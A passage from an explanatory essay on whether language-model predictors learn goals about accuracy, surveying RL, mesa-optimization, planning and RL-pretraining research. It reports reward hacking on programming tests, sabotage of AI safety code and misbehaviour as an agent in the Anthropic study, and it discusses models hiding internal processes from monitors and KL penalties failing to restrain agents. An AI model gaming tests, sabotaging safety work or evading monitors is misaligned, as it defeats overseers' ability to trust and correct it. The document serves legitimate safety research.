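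Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, programming and problems that involve images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one math test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

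The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 word problems it rarely got right and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses explain little of this result. Distilled models, by contrast, stayed ahead of their base models even with many attempts, which fits the difference Venhoff and colleagues found.

It is hard to be sure that a strategy is new to a model trained on much of the internet. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial arithmetic with eleven numbers whose names are scrambled. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers trained one group of small models to reason forward from the start, another to reason backward from the end, and a third to do either. All three groups initially got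 about 80% of the problems right.

After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the models that could use both strategies got at least 95% right, because they had learned which strategy suited which problem. The forward-only models leveled off at around 60%, and the backward-only models at around 50%. Harder practice problems also made the models better at strategies they could already use, but no new strategy appeared.

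A base model's limits aren't fixed, though ordinary methods have trouble moving them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A common method compares several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the reward. Cai and colleagues therefore added worked solutions from a teacher for about 20 problems at or near the model's limit, then ran reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new strategies seem to have come from the teacher, and the reward seems to have made them reliable.

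Models can also solve harder problems by recombining old skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on, using expressions with structures they hadn't seen. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on problems made by joining two others raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights on three-part problems from 46% to 74%. A dangerous plan might likewise consist entirely of steps that a predictor has already learned from people.

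These experiments used much smaller models than today's best, and some used very simple tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. So the results don't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach, but they support the first half of the case for reuse, because training with a reward can quickly draw on abilities that a network learned by predicting.

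### When the reward supplies the goal

Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty for straying from a base model can fail to control an agent because of how a predictor handles unfamiliar situations. If an agent always takes some action, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the base model gives that action. Suppose a trusted person would never take the action. If the base model gave it zero probability, the penalty would be infinite. But in a situation unlike anything in its data, a sensible predictor can't rule the action out. If it gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is only 6.9, and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

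A capable agent may even have a reason to bring about strange situations, because the penalty restrains it less there. The base model's uncertainty is enough to cause this failure, even if it has no goals. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though they considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure. They propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The underlying method has the imitator ask for help when it is uncertain, but an exact version would take far too much computation.

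*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, shows that rewarding one kind of bad behavior can bring out others. The researchers studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appears to have passed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where this cheating was possible.

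The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

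One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time it could, but the other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. Unauthorized cheating seems to have pushed the model toward playing a dishonest character, and it already knew from its training text how such characters behave. This explains the drop better than a strengthened drive to get reward by any means, because a sentence of permission shouldn't have made so much difference to such a drive. On this explanation, the network reuses the knowledge of people it learned from prediction more than any inner optimizer.

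None of these experiments isolates a goal about computation turning into a goal about the world. The math experiments measured correct answers, not preferences about anything outside the problem. In Cohen and colleagues' work and the Anthropic study, researchers rewarded the model for its actions, so any new goal could have come from the reward. To isolate the change, researchers would first have to find a part of a predictor that aims at accurate predictions. They could then give the model tools or further training and check whether the same part had started to choose between outcomes in the world.

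## What predictors have been found to optimize internally

Suppose the first forecaster has ten minutes to estimate the chance of a dock strike and finds that the union's website is down. If she works from a fixed checklist, she leaves that line blank and moves on. If she compares sources by how much they are likely to improve her estimate, she picks the best one still available. If she looks for any way to improve her estimate, she might phone a cousin who works at the docks, even though calling relatives has never been part of her job.

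A network that predicts well may be running a fixed procedure that training has tuned, searching among options using some criterion, or pursuing accuracy as a goal, by new means if the usual ones fail. Under ordinary conditions, all three could produce the same forecast. The argument that a predictor would take over computers to improve its answers assumes that it would look for new means. Experiments have found some striking computation inside predictors, but little that looks like pursuing accuracy in this way.

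### Refining an estimate

Some of the clearest evidence of optimization comes from networks that were never trained on text. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences of vectors (lists of numbers). In the simplest sequences, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a little noise. Every sequence has its own matrix, so a network can't memorize the answer and has to infer the rule from the earlier vectors in the sequence.

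A version with single numbers shows what this involves. The sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, and the rule is to multiply by some number Φ. The total squared error on the two steps seen so far is

L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)²

If Φ starts at 0, the slope of the error is −40, so a gradient descent step of size 0.01 moves Φ to 0.4. A second step moves it to 0.48, and a third to 0.496. The predictions for the number after 2 are then 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, which approach the correct answer of 1. Gradient descent also trains the network's weights, but Φ exists only in the network's activity and changes during a forward pass.

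Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of simplified attention can perform one such step, and found that a trained one-layer network performed almost exactly one. Deeper networks used a better method than repeating this step. In the example, a step of size 1/80 would take Φ straight to 0.5. With vectors, generally no single step size does this, so the layers gradually transformed the problem until one step would go most of the way. In a six-layer network, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention unit with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy.

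Standard transformers gave similar results. As sequences grew longer, the errors of a seven-layer network fell much like those of seven steps of the theoretical method. That method was tuned to predict well, not to imitate the network, which makes the match more convincing.

They then gave the trained networks a new task, a list of separate question-and-answer pairs encoded as vectors. Without retraining, the networks made smaller errors as they saw more examples. But the first layer had learned to pair every item with the one before it, so it also paired each answer with the next, unrelated question, and for a while extra examples made the predictions worse. Putting a specially tuned separator between the examples improved the predictions considerably.

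These networks kept applying the procedure that had worked in training, although a system that pursued accuracy by any means would have had a reason to drop the false pairs. The procedure is a form of optimization, since it moves toward the rule with the lowest squared error, but nothing in the results suggests that the network checks whether lowering that error still leads to good predictions.

Even in this simple setting, the optimizer appears only under certain conditions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the first items of its training sequences meet a particular condition. The learned method recovers the true pattern in the data only if those items meet a stronger condition.

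Language models do something that looks similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) questioned whether gradient descent explains it. Earlier researchers had constructed weights by hand that implement gradient descent, but in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, some of those weight matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, far more than in LLaMa's real matrices. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples also gives the same result in any order, whereas LLaMa-7B's predictions varied when Shen, Mishra and Khashabi reordered eight labeled news stories. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

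These objections are stronger against exact gradient descent than against a rougher method related to it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the rougher method. The paper used sequences in which each visible symbol depends on a hidden state. For example, a diary might record only whether someone carried an umbrella each day. The weather is hidden, tends to persist, and makes carrying an umbrella more or less likely. The best predictor keeps track of how probable each kind of weather is.

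Dai and colleagues gave 12 language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 such processes. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible as the sequences grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched those predictions in every case. In one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, the researchers then copied parts of its activity from one sequence into its processing of another and checked whether the prediction changed to match. Across the two kinds of process they compared, the most effective candidate was a weighted combination of the last few symbols, with weights learned from the sequence itself.

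They conclude that the models use approximations that resemble gradient descent and cover a limited window, even where a longer window would lower the loss. This is evidence for a learned procedure over a drive for accuracy by any means, but it is weak because the models may have been unable to use a longer window.

The same experiment showed that a network can contain information that its later layers don't use, so finding signs of a goal in a network's activity doesn't prove that the goal affects its predictions. In some early layers, the researchers could read off good estimates of the hidden state, but replacing the activity there didn't redirect the prediction. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, they could also read the information, but replacing the activity never redirected the prediction.

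### Deciding when to stop

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built an optimizer into their network, *MesaNet*, rather than relying on training to produce one. Each of MesaNet's special layers contains a standard solver that finds the linear rule with the lowest squared error on the text so far. Training determines what problem the solver works on. A version with a billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens, predicted text about as well on average as an ordinary transformer of the same size. It was worse at retrieving details from earlier in the text, scoring 42% compared with the transformer's 52%.

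The solver can also vary how long it runs. In most layers, the problems solved by one or two units grew harder as the text got longer, while the other units' problems stayed easy. When each unit stopped once its remaining error fell below a set tolerance, the network matched its usual accuracy with about 9 solver steps on average instead of a fixed 30. Cutting the number of steps equally for every unit made predictions worse, especially late in a text.

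MesaNet is therefore a predictor that searches with an explicit criterion and adjusts how much it computes, but engineers wrote both the solver and its stopping rule. The rule is also cruder than the value of computation, because it measures how close the solver is to solving its own problem, not whether solving it would improve the prediction. A unit could run several steps on a detail that makes no difference to the next word.

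Other designs from 2025 vary how many times a token passes through the same layers. Recurrent-depth models run one block of layers repeatedly, and developers can have them stop when another pass barely changes the output. Mixture-of-recursions models include a small trained component, called a router, that determines how many passes each token gets.

Of these mechanisms, the router is the most like the attention director in the five-step argument, because training shapes it to allocate computation where that helps prediction. It can do this by scoring a token from the network's current activity and assigning a number of passes, without predicting what an extra pass would achieve. It can only choose among the numbers of passes it is allowed, so a router with a limit of three has no way to get a fourth for a difficult token.

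### How later predictions shape earlier computation

A standard transformer does the same number of steps for every token, but it can use some of them for work that is only useful for later tokens. Processing a token produces activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Attention lets the model use these activations when it processes later tokens.

Suppose a recipe begins "Serves twelve people". A network processing "twelve" could work out that the recipe needs three times the usual quantities. This would help it predict the number of eggs several lines later, but not the next word, "people".

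Training can reward this because it adds up the log loss over every token in the text. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at token j, and ∇ᵢℓⱼ for how that loss responds to the weights as the network used them at token i. The full training signal is

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

The terms where j equals i improve the prediction made at token i. The terms where j is greater than i reinforce computation at token i that improves later predictions. In the recipe, if the calculation at "twelve" helps the network predict the number of eggs, training strengthens that calculation.

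Gradient descent can favor a network that gives up a little accuracy at one token to gain more at a later one, because the activations computed at the first token can improve later predictions of the same text. The objection that gradient descent would remove any tendency to sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later is therefore right about the predictor's outputs, which can't change the training text, but not about its activations. Training doesn't reward such tradeoffs past the end of the text.

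*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why earlier activations contain information that is useful later. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant now. With *breadcrumbs*, the network computes what helps now, and that happens to help later too. To separate these explanations, Wu, Morris and Levine trained some networks *myopically*, by removing the terms where j is greater than i. These networks could still read earlier activations, but training did not reward them for computing information for later use.

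The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching is very useful. At each position, a network received a random number x. Usually it only had to output x, but occasionally it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A small network can't easily calculate ten sines at once, but it can calculate one at every position and add them up when needed.

Networks with ordinary training learned to do this even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time and any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being used. Their error in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

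The difference between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary text. The researchers trained two networks with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 4.6 million short passages. Ordinary training reached an average log loss of 3.28 and myopic training reached 3.40. A version that couldn't read anything from earlier tokens reached 5.33. So myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, and most of that benefit came from breadcrumbs.

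Another test measured how much preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary network's predictions of the present token. The researchers trained a second network to optimize only its prediction of the present token, but let it read the ordinary network's stored activations. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

However, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Today's largest models are far bigger, and these experiments used passages of only 64 tokens, so current models may prepare for later tokens considerably more than GPT-2 does.

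Gradient descent weighs present accuracy against future accuracy during training, so the network need not do so itself to produce these results. The finished network may calculate sines or recipe quantities automatically. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training could make models safer or easier to understand, since everything a network computed would then serve its next prediction.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

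Rhyming poetry is a better place to look for planning, because the end of a line constrains the words before it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." It could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a language model writing a rhyming couplet represented possible final words for the second line before writing any of it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the result in detail. At the line break, the model's *features* (patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers suppressed those features and strengthened one for "green". This changed the ending, but only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems,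 adding a planned word this way made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. Suppressing these features made the model write a different line that led up to "habit".

The model still rhymed after losing its first choice of word, as someone with a goal would. A procedure that always takes the strongest remaining candidate would also have produced "habit", which was already active as a second candidate. The result is therefore consistent with a small search among rhyming words, and it doesn't show that the model would find a new way to rhyme if its usual one failed. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

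Claude 3.5 Haiku had also had further training after learning to predict, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction alone produces planning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning as having an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to produce that word and to write words that lead up to it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" internally. This counts as planning only if that representation also causes the model to write "is" next, and the model could easily predict "is" without it.

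Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. Turning off the features for the planned word reduced the probability of "an". When a model had failed, making those features five times stronger often fixed the error, including in the medium-sized models.

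Couplets were harder. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that that rhyme influenced the rest of the line.

*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of planning, in rhymes and in answers to questions, across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in the network where researchers can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activity changes the rhyme. Given the results on hidden states, the second is clearly the safer standard of evidence for planning.

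Jacopin tried to reproduce the Anthropic result in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, using seven combinations of model and feature-finding tool. Changing the features affected the rhyme only within the last two tokens before the rhyming word, and the effect was large enough to change the text noticeably in just two of the combinations. Changing them at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. When a model went on to write the whole line, the added word came out as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples.

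Jacopin's method searches for features that make a model output a particular word, so it could miss a plan stored in some other form. In a further test that avoids this problem, he replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. Jacopin concludes that the Anthropic finding doesn't extend to models this small with the tools he used, but he doesn't conclude that it is wrong.

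How far ahead a predictor looks may also depend on what its data require. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a network's activity before an output reveals about its later outputs. The activity was mainly informative about the next few tokens on an artificial grammar, but it was informative much further ahead on path-finding problems. These measurements show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to plan.

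The strongest result here involves a plan that lasts for only one line of verse. The plan concerns which words the model will write, and a reader could see it carried out in the text, so it is a plan about outputs rather than a goal about computation. The result is better evidence that predictors acquire reusable planning machinery than that they manage their own thinking in order to be accurate.

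### Changing activations on request

A system with a goal about its own computation could pursue it better if it could monitor and change its internal states. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, 2025) tested for this ability with a method based on neurofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to alter it.

The models received a series of sentences, each with a label that reflected how strongly the sentence had activated a particular direction in the network. A direction is a pattern across many activations, which might correspond to a topic or tone. From these examples, the models learned to report and control their activity along that direction. But the directions they could report and control made up only a small part of the network's activity.

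According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), success also depends on the number of examples, whether people can interpret the direction, and how much of the network's variation the direction accounts for. Anthropic researchers and others have also inserted a concept directly into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The survey reports that models can identify the concept in some situations. However, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 couldn't detect how long its own written reasoning was.

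A model's account of its own processing may come from text about people. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the one. Its internal activity showed instead that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the network combined the two. A subagent that relied on such descriptions would have a poor action model even of its own computation.

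In Li's experiments, the researchers chose the goal. A model might succeed because words about a topic activate features for that topic, so it needn't have any preference about its internal states. Li warns that models might use their control over these states to hide their internal processes from systems that monitor for signs of harmful behavior. Doing so without being asked would be instrumental behavior, but the experiments tested only whether the models had some of the necessary control.

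A model's behavior would be evidence of a goal about computation only if the model changed its activations without being instructed to, and did so because the change improved its predictions. Even then, training might have taught it a useful habit rather than a goal.

### A test for new means

To rule out habit, researchers can block the predictor's usual method and see what it does instead. Suppose they build a predictor that reads long documents and can reopen a page it no longer has in memory. They train it to reopen pages only when a footnote refers back to one. In every other case, it can get the facts it needs through ordinary attention. The predictor therefore learns what reopening a page does, but training never rewards it for reopening one to recover an ordinary fact.

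The researchers then freeze the weights and block attention to a fact that the next prediction depends on. If the predictor follows a fixed procedure, it will predict worse. If it searches among its usual options, it may spend more time on the text it can still see. If it reopens the page containing the fact, it has used a familiar action for a new purpose.

One success wouldn't be enough to show a goal of accuracy, because the predictor might have learned to reopen pages whenever it is uncertain. The researchers would need to test cases where it is uncertain but can tell that the page won't help. They could also add a penalty for reopening a page and see whether the predictor stops once the penalty exceeds the benefit. And they should repeat the test with several unrelated substitutes, since a goal of accuracy should carry over from one to another more readily than a habit would.

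A predictor that failed the test might still have the goal but not infer that reopening the page would help. To check, the researchers could train a copy to reopen the page when doing so would help. If the copy learned this from only a few examples, the original probably had most of the necessary ability and lacked only the tendency to use it.

The same setup could measure the predictor's horizon and action model. To measure the horizon, researchers could make the reopened page help only with a prediction a hundred tokens later, or only with the next document. To measure the action model, they could replace the page with something outside the predictor's own computation, such as another program's memory in a sealed test environment. If the predictor reopened pages but never took the memory, even when it clearly understood that the memory would help, it would be pursuing accuracy only within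 its own computation. If it took the memory whenever the gain in accuracy outweighed the penalty, it would be behaving as the five-step argument predicts.

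## Whether training rewards wanting to predict well

The page-reopening test would show whether a finished predictor pursues accuracy by new means, but not whether training would produce such a predictor. Ross Nordby argues that ordinary training on text works against this. Since 2024, however, researchers have trained models to write thoughts that improve their predictions, and Nordby's argument applies less well to those models.

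### A distortion that earns nothing

Nordby distinguishes being the machinery of a good predictor from wanting to predict well. As with performing inference and wanting to perform it, the visible difference is instrumental behavior. A predictor that wants to predict well would sometimes make a worse prediction now to make better ones later. According to Nordby, a language model can do this only by shifting some probability to another token that is nearly as good and that helps later predictions, perhaps because it carries a hidden message from the model to itself.

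In ordinary training, this shift raises the expected log loss at that token without reducing the loss on later tokens, because the rest of the text is fixed. Nordby's *Using predictors in corrigible systems* generalizes this by arguing that instrumental behavior that serves anything beyond the current prediction would have to bias some output, so a predictor without such biases cannot have it.

Nordby contrasts this with reinforcement learning that gives a point for every correct prediction over a whole episode (one complete run of a task). An early mistake could then lead to enough correct predictions later to make up for the lost point, so this kind of training would permit a desire to predict well.

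A phone keyboard that predicts two-word messages shows how the two cases differ. Suppose 60% of messages are "call" followed by one of ten equally common names, and the other 40% are "thank you". A keyboard that gives the true probabilities has an expected loss of 0.97 bits on the first word. The second word adds 3.32 bits after "call" and nothing after "thank", which averages 1.99 bits. The total expected loss is 2.96 bits.

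Now suppose the keyboard is biased toward the easy message and gives "thank" a probability of 0.9. Its loss on the first word rises by 1.08 bits, to 2.05. Its loss on the second word stays at 1.99 bits, because people wrote the messages before training began and the keyboard's predictions can't change them.

Under the episode rule, the keyboard guesses one word at a time and gets a point for each correct guess. It also inserts its first guess into the message, and the writer continues from there. Guessing "call" matches the writer's intended word 60% of the time, and the keyboard has a 10% chance of guessing the name that follows, for an expected 0.7 points. Guessing "thank" matches only 40% of the time, but "you" always follows, for an expected 1.4 points. The reward now favors "thank", even though fewer writers intended it.

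Two things changed at once in this example. The reward for the first guess began to include the second word, and the guess began to affect that word. The expected points for each combination are:

| | The guess earns only its own point | The guess also earns the next word's point |
|---|---|---|
| The message is fixed | "call" 0.60, "thank" 0.40 | "call" 1.06, "thank" 0.86 |
| The guess goes into the message | "call" 0.60, "thank" 0.40 | "call" 0.70, "thank" 1.40 |

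"Thank" earns the higher reward only when the reward covers the whole episode and the system's outputs affect what comes next. If only one of these conditions held, the reward would still discourage the distortion.

### What the argument leaves open

A model can help its later predictions through its activations as well as its outputs, contrary to Nordby's claim that it can do so only through its outputs. The experiment on preparing for later tokens showed that training can reward computation that helps only later in the same text. But this computation changes the network's own activations, not the text.

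The argument also shows that training removes the distortion, but training could do that without removing the desire. A keyboard that wants the lowest total loss over both words, and knows that the messages are fixed, would give "call" a probability of 0.6, just like a keyboard that wants nothing. It wouldn't be hiding anything, because accurate probabilities are the best way to get what it wants. The two keyboards would behave differently only once their guesses started going into real messages.

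Log loss therefore penalizes the desire to predict well only in a predictor that wrongly believes its outputs change the text. In other cases, Nordby can still argue that nothing in training favors the desire. This is a weaker reason than a direct penalty to doubt that the desire would arise, but it is still a reason, because a desire that makes no difference to the predictions uses weights that could improve them.

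Nordby also argues that varied training data selects against goals, but this argument works better for most goals than for wanting to predict well. Suppose a predictor trains on games of chess and also on antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a liking for losing pieces affected its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions would get worse, and gradient descent would correct this. The more kinds of text a predictor has to handle, the fewer preferences about the world can survive this process. However, varied data doesn't rule out a desire to predict accurately, because that desire is equally useful in chess, antichess and everything else.

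A predictor that distorted its outputs for later benefit should be poorly calibrated, meaning that events it gave a probability of 0.8 wouldn't happen 80% of the time. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, Nordby notes that GPT-4 became less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after OpenAI trained it further with human feedback. Nordby doesn't take this as confirmation that the model seeks goals, because unstable training methods or an underspecified reward could also have caused the drop.

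### Where Nordby expects the argument to fail

Nordby thinks a predictor is more likely to develop goals if there is too much room for unconstrained computation between its input and its output. In a deliberately absurd example, a predictor passes its text into a simulated fantasy world, where a hero fights through a wizard's labyrinth for years and then sends back a scroll with 50,257 symbols, one for each token in the vocabulary. Log loss scores only the scroll, so the inhabitants of that world could want almost anything. An ordinary language model has much less room for unconstrained computation.

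Nordby is also wary of heavy reinforcement learning with a sparse, distant reward, where the system gets only an occasional score long after the actions that earned it. A simulated two-legged body rewarded only for moving might learn to flop around or exploit a software bug that launches it sideways at extreme speed. A reward that also favors imitating people rules out most of these solutions.

Training on a sparse reward often fails completely when the system starts from nothing, because it rarely encounters the reward. A system that starts as a capable predictor is much more likely to succeed, so Nordby considers it riskier to train one this way. Nordby guesses that such training would make a model useless before it made it dangerous, but would still prefer that developers avoid it.

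Nordby adds that some training methods could fairly be called predictive but leave far more freedom than ordinary training does. Several recent methods fit that description.

### Rewarding thoughts that help

An early example is a method that Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, used to teach a language model with 7 billion weights to think while reading web pages. It works in three steps:

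1. After each token of a passage, the model writes a short thought, such as 16 tokens.
2. The model predicts the following tokens both with and without the thought, and a small added network decides how much weight to give each prediction.
3. The training program checks how much probability the combined prediction gave to the next few true tokens. If a thought did better than the average thought at the same position, training makes it more likely.

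This changes the situation that Nordby's argument relies on. A predictor can't shift its probabilities for the text without raising its expected loss, but the tokens in a thought have no true frequencies to match. The model can write anything there, and it is rewarded only when what it writes improves later predictions. Nordby used this kind of behavior to distinguish wanting to predict well from merely predicting well, and Quiet-STaR reinforces it directly.

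Zelikman and colleagues call Quiet-STaR's objective "non-myopic" because the reward for each thought depends on how well the model predicts several later tokens, four in one of their experiments. But the text is still fixed, because the training program feeds the model the true tokens when it scores a thought, regardless of what the model predicted. Quiet-STaR therefore belongs in the top right of the keyboard table, where the reward covers later tokens but the model can't make the text easier to predict.

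Some of the thoughts were useful. In a passage about magnesium nitride, the model generated the thought that the reaction starts with magnesium, which helped it predict that the next step was heating the metal. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on grade-school math problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions, although it hadn't trained on either test. Thinking made little difference to predictions of the average token and helped most with difficult ones.

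In several runs, the test scores eventually declined as training continued. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that the thoughts were taking on other roles, since the training didn't target those tests. They also warn that the method has no safeguard against harmful patterns of reasoning if they help the model.

Writing a thought after every token takes a lot of compute, so *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages of increasing difficulty and ends with reinforcement learning that returns it to ordinary next-token prediction. A reward for useful thoughts can therefore change how a model predicts even when it writes no thoughts.

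### One point for the right token

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads part of a text, writes a chain of thought and then guesses what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the guess exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training reinforces those that did better than the others.

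This reward no longer favors honest probabilities. In the keyboard example, always guessing "call" earns 0.6 points on average, while guessing "call" 60% of the time and "thank" 40% of the time earns only 0.52. The reward also provides much sparser feedback than log loss, because the model gets a single yes or no for a response of up to 8,192 tokens. The method thus has both features that worry Nordby: a lot of room between input and output, and little information about how to use it. But the reward covers only one guess, and the guess has no effect on the text.

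Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, and trained it to predict the next token in solutions to competition math problems, using only positions where a smaller model was unsure. Before this training, reasoning first lowered the model's accuracy on the hardest tokens from 20.4% to 1.4%. After training, its accuracy with reasoning was 23.8%. Its score on a broad exam also rose, from 68.9% to 71.1%.

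The trained model also reasoned differently. Dong and colleagues counted phrases that signal different kinds of reasoning in its thoughts about the next token and in the original model's thoughts about math problems. Phrases that suggest a hypothesis, such as "probably", were 162% more common in the trained model's thoughts.

The reward doesn't discourage long thoughts. In one published example, the model considers several pairs of fractions, a formatting symbol and the possibility that the text ends, before it settles on the character "4".

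Dong and colleagues say that rewards like the one in Quiet-STaR encourage a model to repeat the target token in its thought, a shortcut that could harm the model, but they give no measurements. Zelikman and colleagues report that some of their model's most useful thoughts were close to continuations of the text. In one, the model wrote "more difficult" just before the word "trickiest" appeared in the text. This could be a shortcut or a legitimate way to work out what comes next.

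### Measuring what a thought contributes

The method in *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) goes back to log probabilities and measures how much a thought improves a single prediction:

reward = ln(probability of the true token after the thought) − ln(probability without a thought)

A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the second probability. If the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.2, a thought that raises this to 0.4 earns a reward of 0.69, and one that lowers it to 0.1 earns −0.69. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the reduction in log loss. They apply the method to one random token per document, usually with 16 thoughts. Training adjusts the model only through the tokens in those thoughts.

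A model gains nothing by getting worse at predicting without thoughts, even though this would make its thoughts look more valuable. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the copy gets worse only if the model does, and that the model would lose reward first. Their formulas contain a better safeguard, because training compares the thoughts about a token with one another and their shared baseline cancels out. If the copy had given the true token a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2, both rewards in the example would be 1.39 higher and the gap between them would be unchanged.

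One of their proofs also shows why the thoughts can't influence the text. Given everything that came before, the thought and the true next token are statistically independent, because the model samples the thought while the token comes from the dataset.

A model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 30.3% on a set of math and science tests before this training and 36.0% after it. Ordinary training on the same data brought it to only 30.9%. The advantage shrank but remained after all the models went through the same later training. A 12-billion-weight model improved from 42.8% to 61.3%, although its score on one math competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2%.

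The researchers also varied the maximum length of a thought in the smaller model. On a slightly different average, the model scored 34.0% before training:

| Maximum length in tokens | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| 64 | 11.5% |
| 512 | 24.7% |
| 1,024 | 38.9% |
| 2,048 | 42.2% |
| 4,096 | 42.2% |

The last increase roughly doubled the amount of thinking and gained 0.04 percentage points. A system that weighed the value of computation would have stopped earlier, but this reward doesn't penalize thinking, so the researchers had to choose the limit of 2,048 themselves.

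They also read 50 thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant. In one thought, about a news story on a school ornament contest in West Virginia, the model predicted that the next sentence would add a detail, such as what the winning classes would receive. The thought also included an instruction to keep the neutral tone of a news article.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also reason without writing anything down. In looped language models, as in recurrent-depth ones, each extra pass through the same layers refines the hidden state, the internal numbers the model uses to make its prediction. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang et al., 2026) applied reinforcement learning to these passes in Ouro, a model that can make up to four passes per token.

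Their reward for stopping after pass k is

R(k) = (ln p − ln q) − λ(k − r)

Here p is the probability the model gives the true token after pass k. A slowly updated copy of the model, the "teacher", would stop after pass r and give that token probability q. The penalty for each extra pass is λ, which is higher for easy tokens.

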